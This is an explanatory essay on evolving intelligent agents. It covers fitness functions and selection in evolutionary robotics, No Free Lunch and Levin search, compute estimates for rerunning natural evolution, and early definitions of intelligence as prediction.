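# Designing environments and fitness measures for evolving intelligent agents

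## What does it mean to evolve an agent toward a chosen behaviour?

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that borrow inheritance, variation and selection from biology. To evolve an agent, meaning a robot or simulated creature that senses its surroundings and acts on them, a researcher starts with a population of random agents, tests every one, keeps the best, and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. The researcher repeats this over many generations instead of writing the agent's behaviour by hand. When applied to robots, this practice is called evolutionary robotics. It took shape in the early 1990s with groups in California, Lausanne, Sussex and Italy (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016, *Evolutionary Robotics*). Evolving neural networks, with or without a robot, is called neuroevolution.

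To evolve an agent toward a chosen behaviour, an experimenter decides in advance what the agent should do and turns that decision into a score that determines which agents reproduce. Natural evolution has no experimenter, and some artificial worlds have no score either. Most of the engineering work, though, follows this pattern, which Doncieux and colleagues (2015) describe in *Evolutionary robotics*.

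### One generation, step by step

Take a small wheeled robot whose task is to reach a lamp. The field calls this phototaxis, and Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, a survey of experiments with real robots, considered it typical of the difficulty of much of the work up to that time. The robot has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors that face forward, one on the left and one on the right. Its controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into actions, is about as small as a network can be. Each wheel's speed is a weighted sum of the two readings, L and R, plus a constant:

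left wheel = a·L + b·R + c

right wheel = d·L + e·R + f

Six numbers determine this robot's behaviour. Together they form its genome, the string that encodes an agent and passes, with changes, to its offspring. If the genome is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and the lamp is to the robot's left, so that L is 0.8 and R is 0.3, the left wheel gets a speed of 0.55 and the right wheel 0.95. The robot therefore turns left, toward the lamp. Swapping the 0.1s and 0.9s makes it turn away.

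Nobody types in the good genome. A computer fills 100 genomes with random numbers, and the loop begins. (The population size, and the numbers for selection below, come from an example that Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) give in their textbook *Neuroevolution*.)

Each genome now gets a trial, which is one test of one agent from a set starting state to a set end. The robot starts two metres from the lamp, facing a random direction, and runs for thirty seconds. Many of the first hundred robots will go in circles or back into a wall. Researchers mostly run trials in simulation because physical trials are slow and wear out the robots. When the Lausanne group evolved controllers directly on the Khepera, a wheeled robot five centimetres across, a successful controller took up to ten days of continuous running, according to Silva and colleagues.

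The fitness function is the rule that turns performance in a trial into the number used for choosing parents. For the lamp robot, it could be 1 − d/2, where d is the final distance from the lamp in metres and negative scores are counted as zero. A robot that stops half a metre short scores 0.75, and one that spins on the spot scores 0. A stricter rule would give 1 for touching the lamp and 0 for everything else. In a harder task, if none of the first hundred robots touches the lamp, they all score 0 under the strict rule and the choice of parents is random. Under the graded rule, a robot that closed half the distance still scores higher than one that closed none of it.

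A bad controller can score well in a single trial by luck. For example, a robot that can only drive straight ahead does well at approaching a lamp if it happens to start out facing it. The usual remedy is to average fitness over several trials, which can make a large difference. Risi and colleagues report an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker on random terrain, where success meant averaging above 300 points over 100 trials. When each agent's fitness was based on one run, the best agent later averaged only 220 to 230. The evolved walker passed 300 when fitness was the mean of 16 runs, although this took sixteen times as much simulation.

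After scoring the genomes, the algorithm keeps the best 20 and deletes the other 80, a method called truncation selection. Alternatives include tournament selection, which draws a small group at random and takes its best member, and roulette-wheel selection, which gives every genome a chance of becoming a parent that rises with its fitness. Truncation tends to settle quickly on one kind of solution, but the population loses variety as a result.

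Copies of the 20 survivors, changed by recombination and mutation, fill the 80 empty places. Recombination builds a child from two parents, for instance by taking each of the six numbers from one parent or the other at random. Mutation adds a small random amount to some of the numbers. The population is then back at 100, and the next round of trials starts. The loop stops after a fixed number of evaluations, or when a robot performs well enough.

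The literature often pictures evolution as movement across a fitness landscape, in which every possible genome lies next to those one mutation away and has a height equal to its fitness. The population is a cloud of points that gradually moves uphill. The lamp robot's landscape has six dimensions besides height. The picture helps more with thinking than with calculation. Nelson and colleagues describe the landscapes of real robot controllers as extremely rugged and mostly beyond analysis, and they point out that the only practical way to tell a good network from a bad one is to run it.

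The lamp experiment has a physical counterpart. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) used a population of real robots that reproduced with one another while they performed their task. The evolved controllers beat one designed by hand, in what the paper calls a simple application. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the number of robots as eight.

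### Four choices, and which of them state the goal

The experimenter chooses how to encode the robot, what environment to test it in, which fitness function to use and how to select parents. Only the fitness function specifies the desired behaviour, in this case through the formula 1 − d/2, which rewards robots for ending up near the lamp.

The encoding determines which behaviours evolution can find. The six-number controller has no memory. If a wall hides the lamp and both sensors read zero, the wheels turn at the constant speeds c and f, and the robot can only go straight or in a circle. No fitness function can make a robot with this controller search a building room by room. The selection rule affects how fast the population's fitness rises and how much variety survives along the way, but it doesn't refer to the lamp.

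The environment makes the behaviour reachable, but it also affects what the formula rewards, even though nothing in it marks the lamp as good. In an empty room, a robot that keeps getting closer to the lamp will reach it. In a building full of corridors, the robot may have to move away from the lamp before it can approach, so straight-line distance becomes a poor guide, as Nelson and colleagues point out about this task. They add that designers bring in their own knowledge of the solution through the choice of sensors, training environments and starting conditions. If every trial starts with the robot facing the lamp, for example, driving forward is enough to succeed. A behavioural specification, the statement made before the search of what an agent must do to count as successful, therefore depends in practice on both the fitness function and the trials.

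The same survey nevertheless singles out the fitness function as often limiting the quality of controllers for complex tasks. Scores level off in later generations because the function no longer distinguishes one agent from another. The survey bases this judgement on published work and concedes that most failed attempts probably never reached print, so the literature is a poor guide to how often a sensible-looking function fails. There is also little standard method for choosing a fitness function, and Doncieux and colleagues call the field's choice of target behaviours and environments largely ad hoc.

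### How this differs from gradients and reinforcement learning

Most neural networks outside this field learn by gradient descent. To train the lamp robot that way, a designer would prepare a table of sensor readings with the correct wheel speeds for each. The training program compares the network's output with the table, uses backpropagation to work out how the error would change with each of the six weights, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. An evolutionary trial instead yields a single number for the whole genome, which doesn't show which weights were responsible for the result.

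Knowing the correct answer for each input helps in training a network. Risi and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and with backpropagation it classified 98.9% of the test images correctly. The best evolutionary method reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm, close to the loop described above, reached 82.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 82% and 99%. For robots, a table of correct actions seldom exists, and a person who knew enough to write one could use it to build the controller directly.

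Reinforcement learning needs no table, because the designer supplies a reward signal instead. This is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the agent adjusts its behaviour during its own lifetime to collect more reward. A lamp robot rewarded for every centimetre gained could discover within one trial that turning left earns reward when the left sensor is bright. In evolution, the controller is scored as a whole, after the trial ends. In *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) regard this as a very wasteful use of experience. An agent that makes one bad move in one situation gets no information about which move it was, and the mistake disappears only if the agents that make it die off.

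Advocates of evolution answer that rewards often come late or rarely, which makes identifying the action that earned them close to guesswork. The two-legged walker gives them some support. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 240 to 250 points on the same terrain, while the evolved walker passed 300. But evolution did worse than PPO when each agent was scored on only one run. It won because fitness was measured better, so the result reflects the scoring at least as much as evolution. Meeden (1996), in *An Incremental Approach To Developing Intelligent Neural Network Controllers For Robots*, compared an evolutionary algorithm with a form of backpropagation driven by reinforcement on a single robot. The study varied how explicit the goals were and how promptly reinforcement came, and found that the two methods had complementary strengths. The methods also overlap, since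 some evolution strategies estimate a gradient from every score in the population, including the bad ones.

All of these methods need an external score. Gradient training gets it from labelled data and an error measure, reinforcement learning from a reward signal, and evolution from a fitness function. In each case a person has to define good performance, and a badly chosen measure is as likely to produce the wrong behaviour under gradient training as under evolution.

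### Turing's child machine

The proposal came four decades before the experiments. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set a behavioural test for machines, the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He then asked how anyone could write the program, which he guessed might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they discarded none of their work.

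To get round this, Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and educating it. The first attempt was unlikely to be good, so the experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. The experimenter judges how well the machine learns, whereas the lamp robot is scored on what it already does.

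Turing gave two reasons to hope that this process would be faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed the measurement up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. The standard loop mutates at random, so it keeps only the first advantage. It keeps that one only in part, because a fitness function is written once, before anyone has seen what the agents will do, whereas Turing's experimenter judges each machine afresh.

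He also saw a limit to teaching by score. If rewards and punishments are the only channel between teacher and pupil, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He wanted other channels too, such as a language for giving orders. He had tried to teach a simple child machine, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the result to count as a real success.

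Another passage in the paper fits less well with an emphasis on judgement. Turing describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and recommends searching at random over going through the possibilities in order. He illustrates this with the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example is odd because counting up from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random draws would need about 150 on average. He argues that satisfactory behaviours are probably very numerous, so random draws should soon find one, and adds that evolution uses the random method too. This conflates evolution with blind search. Random drawing and orderly counting are both blind, because the scores of earlier candidates don't affect which candidates come next. In evolution, mutations are random, but candidates with higher scores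 are more likely to become parents, so earlier scores do affect later candidates.

### The claim at issue

The lamp robot is too easy to show whether that difference matters. A few of 100 random sets of six numbers would probably steer it toward the light, so guessing would be enough. Guessing is much less likely to work on larger problems. Poole and Mackworth calculate that even a very small game with 250 states and four actions has 4²⁵⁰ possible controllers, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

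Since Lawrence Fogel evolved predictors in the 1960s, researchers following Turing have mostly relied on a fitness score to guide evolution. Nelson and colleagues hold that success ultimately depends on a fitness function that can identify successful behaviour without dictating how the agent produces it. The claim to test is that agents evolve intelligent behaviour because someone has specified it beforehand and rewarded the steps toward it, and that no amount of search is enough without this. Some rival searches reward agents only for behaving differently from their predecessors, and some simulated ecologies have no stated goal. If these produce intelligent behaviour as reliably, researchers' trust in fitness scores is misplaced.

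## Could enough computing power make up for a poor specification?

Unlike evolution, blind search doesn't require anyone to reward partial success. The experimenter writes a test for the finished product, and a computer draws candidates until one passes. A faster computer draws more candidates in the same time. Whether speed could replace a graded score depends on how quickly the number of possible candidates grows, which is easiest to see in a puzzle that doesn't involve robots.

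### Guessing a hundred bits

Suppose the target is one particular string of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and finding the target by random drawing takes that many attempts on average. A computer that tests a billion strings a second would need 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ strings a second would need 40,000 years. Each added bit doubles the work, so a target 20 bits longer would take the faster machine about 40 billion years.

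The computer could also alter one string a little at a time and score it by the number of positions that match the target. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) analyses the simplest search of this kind, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child in each generation. The algorithm starts from a random string. It makes each child by copying the parent and flipping each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, so on average one of the hundred bits changes. The child replaces the parent if its score is at least as high.

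If s bits of an n-bit string are still wrong, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/s children. For a 100-bit string, that is five or six children when 50 bits are wrong and about 270 when only one is. Adding up the waits gives roughly e × n × ln n, or about 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits.

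This figure is a little too high, partly because it ignores children that improve by several bit flips at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the average as en ln(n) − 1.8925n + (e/2) ln(n) + 0.5978, or about 1,070 evaluations. If each child differs from its parent in exactly one bit, the average falls to about 450, by a formula in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019), since the standard rule wastes more than a third of its evaluations on copies of the parent. Doubling the string to 200 bits squares the number of candidates but raises the standard rule's average only from about 1,070 to about 2,500.

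Suppose instead that the complete target scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Theorists call this problem Needle. Every child now ties with its parent and replaces it, so the string drifts at random until it hits the target. No algorithm can average fewer than (|S| + 1)/2 attempts, where |S| is the number of candidates, according to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), and trying strings in random order without repeats already achieves that. For 100 bits this is about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) notes that the limit applies to both hill-climbers and evolutionary algorithms.

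The two scores differ in how much information each evaluation provides. Identifying the target takes 100 bits. A score between 0 and 100 has 101 possible values, so it can provide at most 6.7 bits, and no method could reliably finish in fewer than about 15 evaluations. A bound in *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012), roughly 2n/log n, suggests that about 30 would be enough for an ideal method. The mutating search uses only the comparison between child and parent, which provides at most one bit and often less. Under the all-or-nothing score, a failure eliminates one string out of 10³⁰ and provides about 10⁻³⁰ bits. Turing's limit on what a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments applies here.

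However, the puzzle makes the graded score look more useful than it would be in practice. The scoring program can count matching bits only because it already contains the answer. The designer of a robot's fitness function knows what the robot should do, but not which genome will make it do so. Each bit in the puzzle also contributes to the score independently, whereas changing one weight in a real controller may help only if several others change too.

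A search needs far more tests when the score is coarser. Suppose a 100-bit target is divided into ten blocks of ten bits, the score rises only when a whole block is right, and the search is given the positions of the blocks. It can redraw one block at random until the score rises, which takes 1,024 draws on average, or about 10,000 for all ten blocks. With two blocks of fifty bits, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁵. At a billion tests a second, the search would still finish within a month. If each test were a thirty-second robot trial simulated at a thousand times real speed, the search would take two million years.

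Computing power can make up for missing rewards, but only inefficiently. Each doubling of speed lets a search cross a gap one bit wider, so a computer a million times faster gains about twenty bits. Adding one intermediate reward in the middle of a fifty-bit gap helps more, because it leaves two gaps of twenty-five bits each.

### No Free Lunch

The mutating search beat blind search because strings close to the target had high scores. Without some such regularity, guided search has no advantage. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in a very general form in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

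Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that assigns a score in Y to each candidate in X. An algorithm is any rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks one not yet tried. After m tries it has produced a list of m scores, d. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

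where each sum runs over every possible problem f. If all problems count equally, then, every algorithm has the same average chance of producing any given list of scores, and so the same average performance by any measure based on that list. Random search is one of these algorithms. So is a hill-climber that always moves in the wrong direction.

A small example shows why. There are four two-bit strings, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible problems. If an algorithm tries 00 and finds that it scores 1, eight problems remain. 01 scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four, and the same is true of 10 and 11. The first result therefore gives no guidance about where to look next, and the same argument works for sets of any size.

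The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that random search is as good as evolution for finding robot controllers. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates, and in nearly all of these, similar candidates have unrelated scores. Wolpert and Macready accept that no class of problems met in practice looks like this, but they warn that the existence of some structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The practitioner has to know what the structure is and build it into the search. They also caution against generalising from an algorithm's success on a few sample problems, and researchers have usually tested methods for evolving robots on only a few such problems.

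Wolpert and Macready note that the averages are also equal over a smaller set of problems, obtained by shuffling one fixed collection of scores among the candidates in every possible way. The Needle problems form such a set, because moving the single 1 to another string gives another Needle problem. The result doesn't apply to the score that counts matching bits, since shuffling its values would destroy the link between closeness to the target and a high score.

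The theorem counts only distinct evaluations, so it ignores running time and the evaluations that real evolutionary algorithms waste by revisiting old candidates. It also allows one algorithm to beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many.

The theorem only partly supports the claim that intelligent behaviour needs a specification and rewards for steps toward it. A search method must match the problem to do better than random search. The knowledge needed for that match can go into a graded fitness function, but it can also go into the genetic encoding, the mutation rule or the physics of the world. The proof does not require anyone to have described the behaviour first.

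Marvin Minsky had made a similar point informally much earlier, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He argued that being able to tell which of two attempts is better is not enough to improve on exhaustive search. The searcher also needs what he called a heuristic connection, some sense in which a new attempt can resemble the successful old ones. In the lamp robot, that connection is mutation, which usually produces small changes in steering.

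### Searching through programs

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that is close to the best possible for blind search. It tries programs that might print an answer, instead of trying answers directly. In round k, every program of length l bits, up to k, gets 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps of computing time, so shorter programs get more. Whenever a program prints an answer, the search tests it and stops if it passes. If no answer passes, the next round gives each program twice as much time.

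If some program of l bits produces a passing answer in t steps, including the time for the test, Levin's search finds an answer within a small multiple of 2ˡ × t steps, without knowing the program beforehand. For a given program, the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem becomes, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. But that constant can be huge. For a program of 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, it is again about 10³⁰, and for one of 200 bits it is about 10⁶⁰.

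The program could be a short recipe for a mind rather than a finished one. It could learn or grow, like Turing's child machine, or run its own evolutionary search. This helps somewhat because it makes l smaller, but t then includes all the time the mind takes to develop.

Levin's search also needs a test for success. It suits problems such as finding the factors of a large number, where a quick multiplication shows whether an answer is right. Without a test, the computer would keep printing answers with nothing to make it stop at a correct one. For an intelligent agent, the test is the behavioural specification. Levin's method does not need rewards for partial progress, but somebody must still define success precisely enough for a program to check it. Minsky regarded every problem with such a test as trivial in one sense, because exhaustive search will eventually solve it. He considered this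 approach hopeless in practice, estimating that a full search would involve 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess.

Richard Friedberg had already tried to do better than exhaustive search on programs. At IBM, he simulated a very simple computer, which he named Herman, on an IBM 704. Herman ran programs of 64 instructions. A "Teacher" program checked whether each run had solved the set problem, and a "Learner" used the results to choose later instructions. As described in *A Learning Machine: Part I* (1958), the Learner favoured, at each of the 64 locations, the instruction that had most often accompanied success. A typical task was to read two stored bits and write their logical AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

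Friedberg's machine solved some extremely simple problems, but by Minsky's account it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg was dissatisfied with how it had succeeded. In The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he compared his progress to that of someone who has noticed paper sticking to a comb and hopes to discover radio.

The specification was precise. AND has four inputs and one right answer for each, so the Teacher could judge every run correctly. But it reported only success or failure, and the Learner had to divide the credit among 64 instructions. An instruction that is useful in one program may be useless in another, because working programs depend on groups of instructions. Minsky also blamed the "mesa phenomenon", in which most small changes to a program don't affect its performance and the rest affect it greatly.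 Changing one instruction at a time kept the search among similar programs that performed equally well, whereas random drawing would have sampled from the whole range of programs.

The follow-up, *A Learning Machine: Part II* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), changed the program generator, compared machines with and without the scoring mechanism, and reached a more favorable conclusion, that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky disagreed because the revised system was still slightly worse than chance, even with some useful instructions supplied at the start. He thought that each improvement merely made the search more random.

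Minsky's argument is more convincing, because beating a machine without scoring means little if both do worse than guessing. Friedberg and colleagues did succeed when they split problems into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty, but according to Minsky, that demonstration used no reinforcement mechanism. The experiments thus show that a guided search can do worse than a blind one even with a perfect description of success, and that a person can make the search succeed by dividing up the problem.

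### Rerunning natural evolution

Minsky expected that a learner would need a graded sequence of easier problems to solve hard ones, unless it started with advanced resources or had exploratory powers found perhaps only in organic evolution. Evolution produced intelligent animals without anyone designing such a sequence, so an experimenter with a large enough computer might simply simulate the process.

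The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly in 2004 that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. He inferred that evolution could not have searched the space of possible genomes by brute force, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) report in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*. Each letter of DNA carries two bits, so a stretch of only 67 letters has 2¹³⁴ possible variants, which is more than even Baum's larger figure (about 2¹³³), and a typical gene runs to hundreds of letters or more.

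Baum's argument has a gap, because the computing power blind search needs depends on the fraction of genomes that would produce intelligence, which nobody knows, rather than on the total number of genomes. Shulman and Bostrom add that Baum considered only one planet, and that brute force spread over enough planets might succeed on one of them. Even if Baum is right, his argument counts only against blind search and doesn't support the case for specification. Natural selection rewarded small improvements in many abilities, because creatures that survived left offspring, although nobody had defined intelligence. Only the first self-copier had to arise without selection, and programmers have seen self-copying programs appear in pools of random programs.

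Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to rerun evolution by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has. They raised the resulting total of 10²⁴ neurons to 10²⁵ to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals. To simulate a billion years of nervous systems in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than real time. Each second, the computer must therefore do 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ times the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second.

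That amount of computation depends on the model of the neuron. Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and the total number of operations in a run is measured in FLOP. The table gives the speeds found by multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, along with the total FLOP for the year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total over one year (FLOP) |
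|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure is consistent with their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too low. Reaching 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with one operation every thousand seconds, while their least demanding model uses about one per second.

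The discrepancy affects one of Shulman and Bostrom's conclusions. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, to 10³¹ FLOPS, which is the bottom of their printed range. They nevertheless say that a century would not close the gap, which fits the recalculated figure of 10³⁴ better than their printed range.

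Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation, which she called the evolution anchor, for a report on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive. She took nematodes, tiny worms, as the typical ancestor. With about 10²¹ of them alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, the total is 10²⁵ operations a second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds that nervous systems have existed, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Sempere reproduces the passage in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

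This figure is a total, so it can't be compared directly with a range in operations per second. The matching total from Shulman and Bostrom is 3 × 10⁴¹, at the low end of the table. The two estimates agree so closely because 10²⁵ neurons at one operation a second require the same computing power as Cotra's worms, and both calculations cover roughly the same period. The agreement is little evidence of accuracy, since a more detailed neuron model would raise the total by up to ten orders of magnitude.

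Published estimates put the largest AI training runs of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest since then have probably used more. Even a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of ten trillion. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her final average. For that anchor, she assumed that present methods are about as efficient as natural selection, which many people would regard as pessimistic.

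### The cost of a world

The estimates so far cover the computation needed to simulate brains, but not the environment they would sense and act on. Sempere objects that a simulated neuron fires in response to stimuli, so the program must also compute the world that supplies them. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He doesn't say how large the underestimate is, because nobody knows how detailed a world would have to be for intelligence to evolve in it. His examples range from the game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, which would need more computing power than present weather supercomputers have.

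Defenders of the estimate reply that giving the environment as much computing power as the brains would only double the total, which matters little for a figure this rough. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOPS evenly across the Earth's surface (5 × 10¹⁴ square metres) gives about 2 × 10¹² FLOPS for each 10-by-10-metre square. That is four times Sempere's figure for Minecraft, and perhaps enough for decent physics at the scale of a dog or a crow.

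Divided among 10²¹ nematodes, the budget allows only 10,000 operations a second to simulate each worm's entire surroundings. If every worm needed a world that took as much computation as Minecraft, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The dispute therefore depends on whether the smallest animals needed rich surroundings for intelligence to evolve later in larger ones. A world where creatures meet one another and can alter their surroundings is also harder to split among many processors than a set of separate games.

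Misha Yagudin, whose comments Sempere reports, sensibly suggested judging the extra computation by its size. An extra 10% would be lost in the model's imprecision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10¹⁰ would be a disaster. He expected AI to need less computation than evolution did.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but made little headway, so they turned to energy instead. They converted the energy of all the sunlight that has reached the Earth into operations, assuming the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, and got upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. An earlier version of the argument used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation and gave a bound four to six orders of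 magnitude higher.

The calculation is an unpolished draft, and it doesn't really address Sempere's point. Sunlight limits how much computing living things could have done, but not how much a computer would need to do to simulate wind, soil and predators, which didn't have to be computed in nature.

Shulman and Bostrom thought simulating the environment might take little computing power because it need not resemble the Earth. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning and leave out most of the physics. They rejected using robots in the real world to avoid the computing demands of simulation, because robots operate at ordinary speed and important evolutionary steps might then take millions of years.

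### How much a designed score might save

Natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it was not directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe several sources of this waste. Larger brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection often worked against them. In a deadly environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection went into arms races between immune systems and parasites, and organisms kept producing mutations that had already killed their ancestors' siblings.

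A designer could avoid much of this. Shane Legg, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, proposed selecting agents directly by tests of intelligence. The designer could make the tests harder in small steps and change the selection rule when a population stopped improving. Agents wouldn't need to evolve a metabolism, since computers run on electricity. With a good test, the designer might also be able to evaluate an agent in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate a whole life.

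Shulman and Bostrom say they can't estimate the total saving, and that for all anyone knows it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to a training run of 10²⁸ requires a saving of 13 orders, so a saving of 10 would leave the project out of reach, while 25 would make it easy.

The hundred-bit string shows that a saving of 25 orders of magnitude isn't absurd, since counting the matching bits reduced 10³⁰ attempts to about 10³. But that count relied on already knowing the target string. With agents, a large saving would require tests that reliably reward the precursors of intelligence, and nobody has shown what all of those precursors are. Using computing power in place of good specification is therefore feasible only if the tests are themselves well specified, although an experimenter with 10⁴¹ operations and a suitable world could perhaps succeed without such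 tests.

### Earth as a sample of one

All these estimates assume that one rerun would be enough. Evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life produce such minds. Under Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces them. In both cases, every civilisation that wonders about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer can see.

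If Hard Intelligence were true, a single simulated run of evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP and have only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligence. Reducing the computation needed to simulate the environment or the neurons would make no practical difference to those odds.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this position. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that humans evolved does not, alone, favour either possibility. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. On that assumption, anyone who starts out undecided should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as its rival.

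That number would outweigh any biological evidence to the contrary, which makes the Self-Indication Assumption hard to accept as a guide here. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that, under this assumption, anyone who gives even a tiny initial probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. Defenders of the assumption may accept such odd results, but an engineer deciding whether to attempt a rerun of evolution would want some evidence from biology.

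Abilities that evolved outside the human line can provide evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose echolocation arises on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us. Human existence didn't depend on bats, so finding echolocation on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of the 100% hypothesis by 100. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small worm with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants evolved comparable abilities separately. Evolving a crow's nervous system from a worm's therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

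Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and nervous systems like theirs may have been extremely unlikely to arise. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because humans might have pre-empted any rivals by occupying the niche and driving their nearest relatives extinct. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be built up into anything like a human one, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner.

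Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, unless one accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, the evolutionary record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways in which that could be so. An experimenter can start with working neurons and so skip whatever luck their evolution required, but there is no such shortcut from crow to human intelligence. A graded score could speed up that stretch if small improvements lead from one to the other. Otherwise, the experimenter faces the fifty-bit block again, with a gap of unknown size.

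## How can intelligent behaviour be defined before any agent shows it?

To select for intelligence, an experimenter needs to define it before the agents exist, in a form that a program can apply. Several researchers have proposed definitions that produce a numerical score. These definitions measure different things and require very different amounts of computation, and an unintelligent agent can score well on each of them.

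### Predicting the next symbol

In 1966 Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh defined intelligent behaviour as predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a response that suits some goal. *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a set of lecture slides named after their book, describes how they evolved agents to meet this definition. The environment was a string of symbols, and the agent had to predict the next symbol.

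Their agents were finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only memory. Each time it reads a symbol, a table determines which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next.

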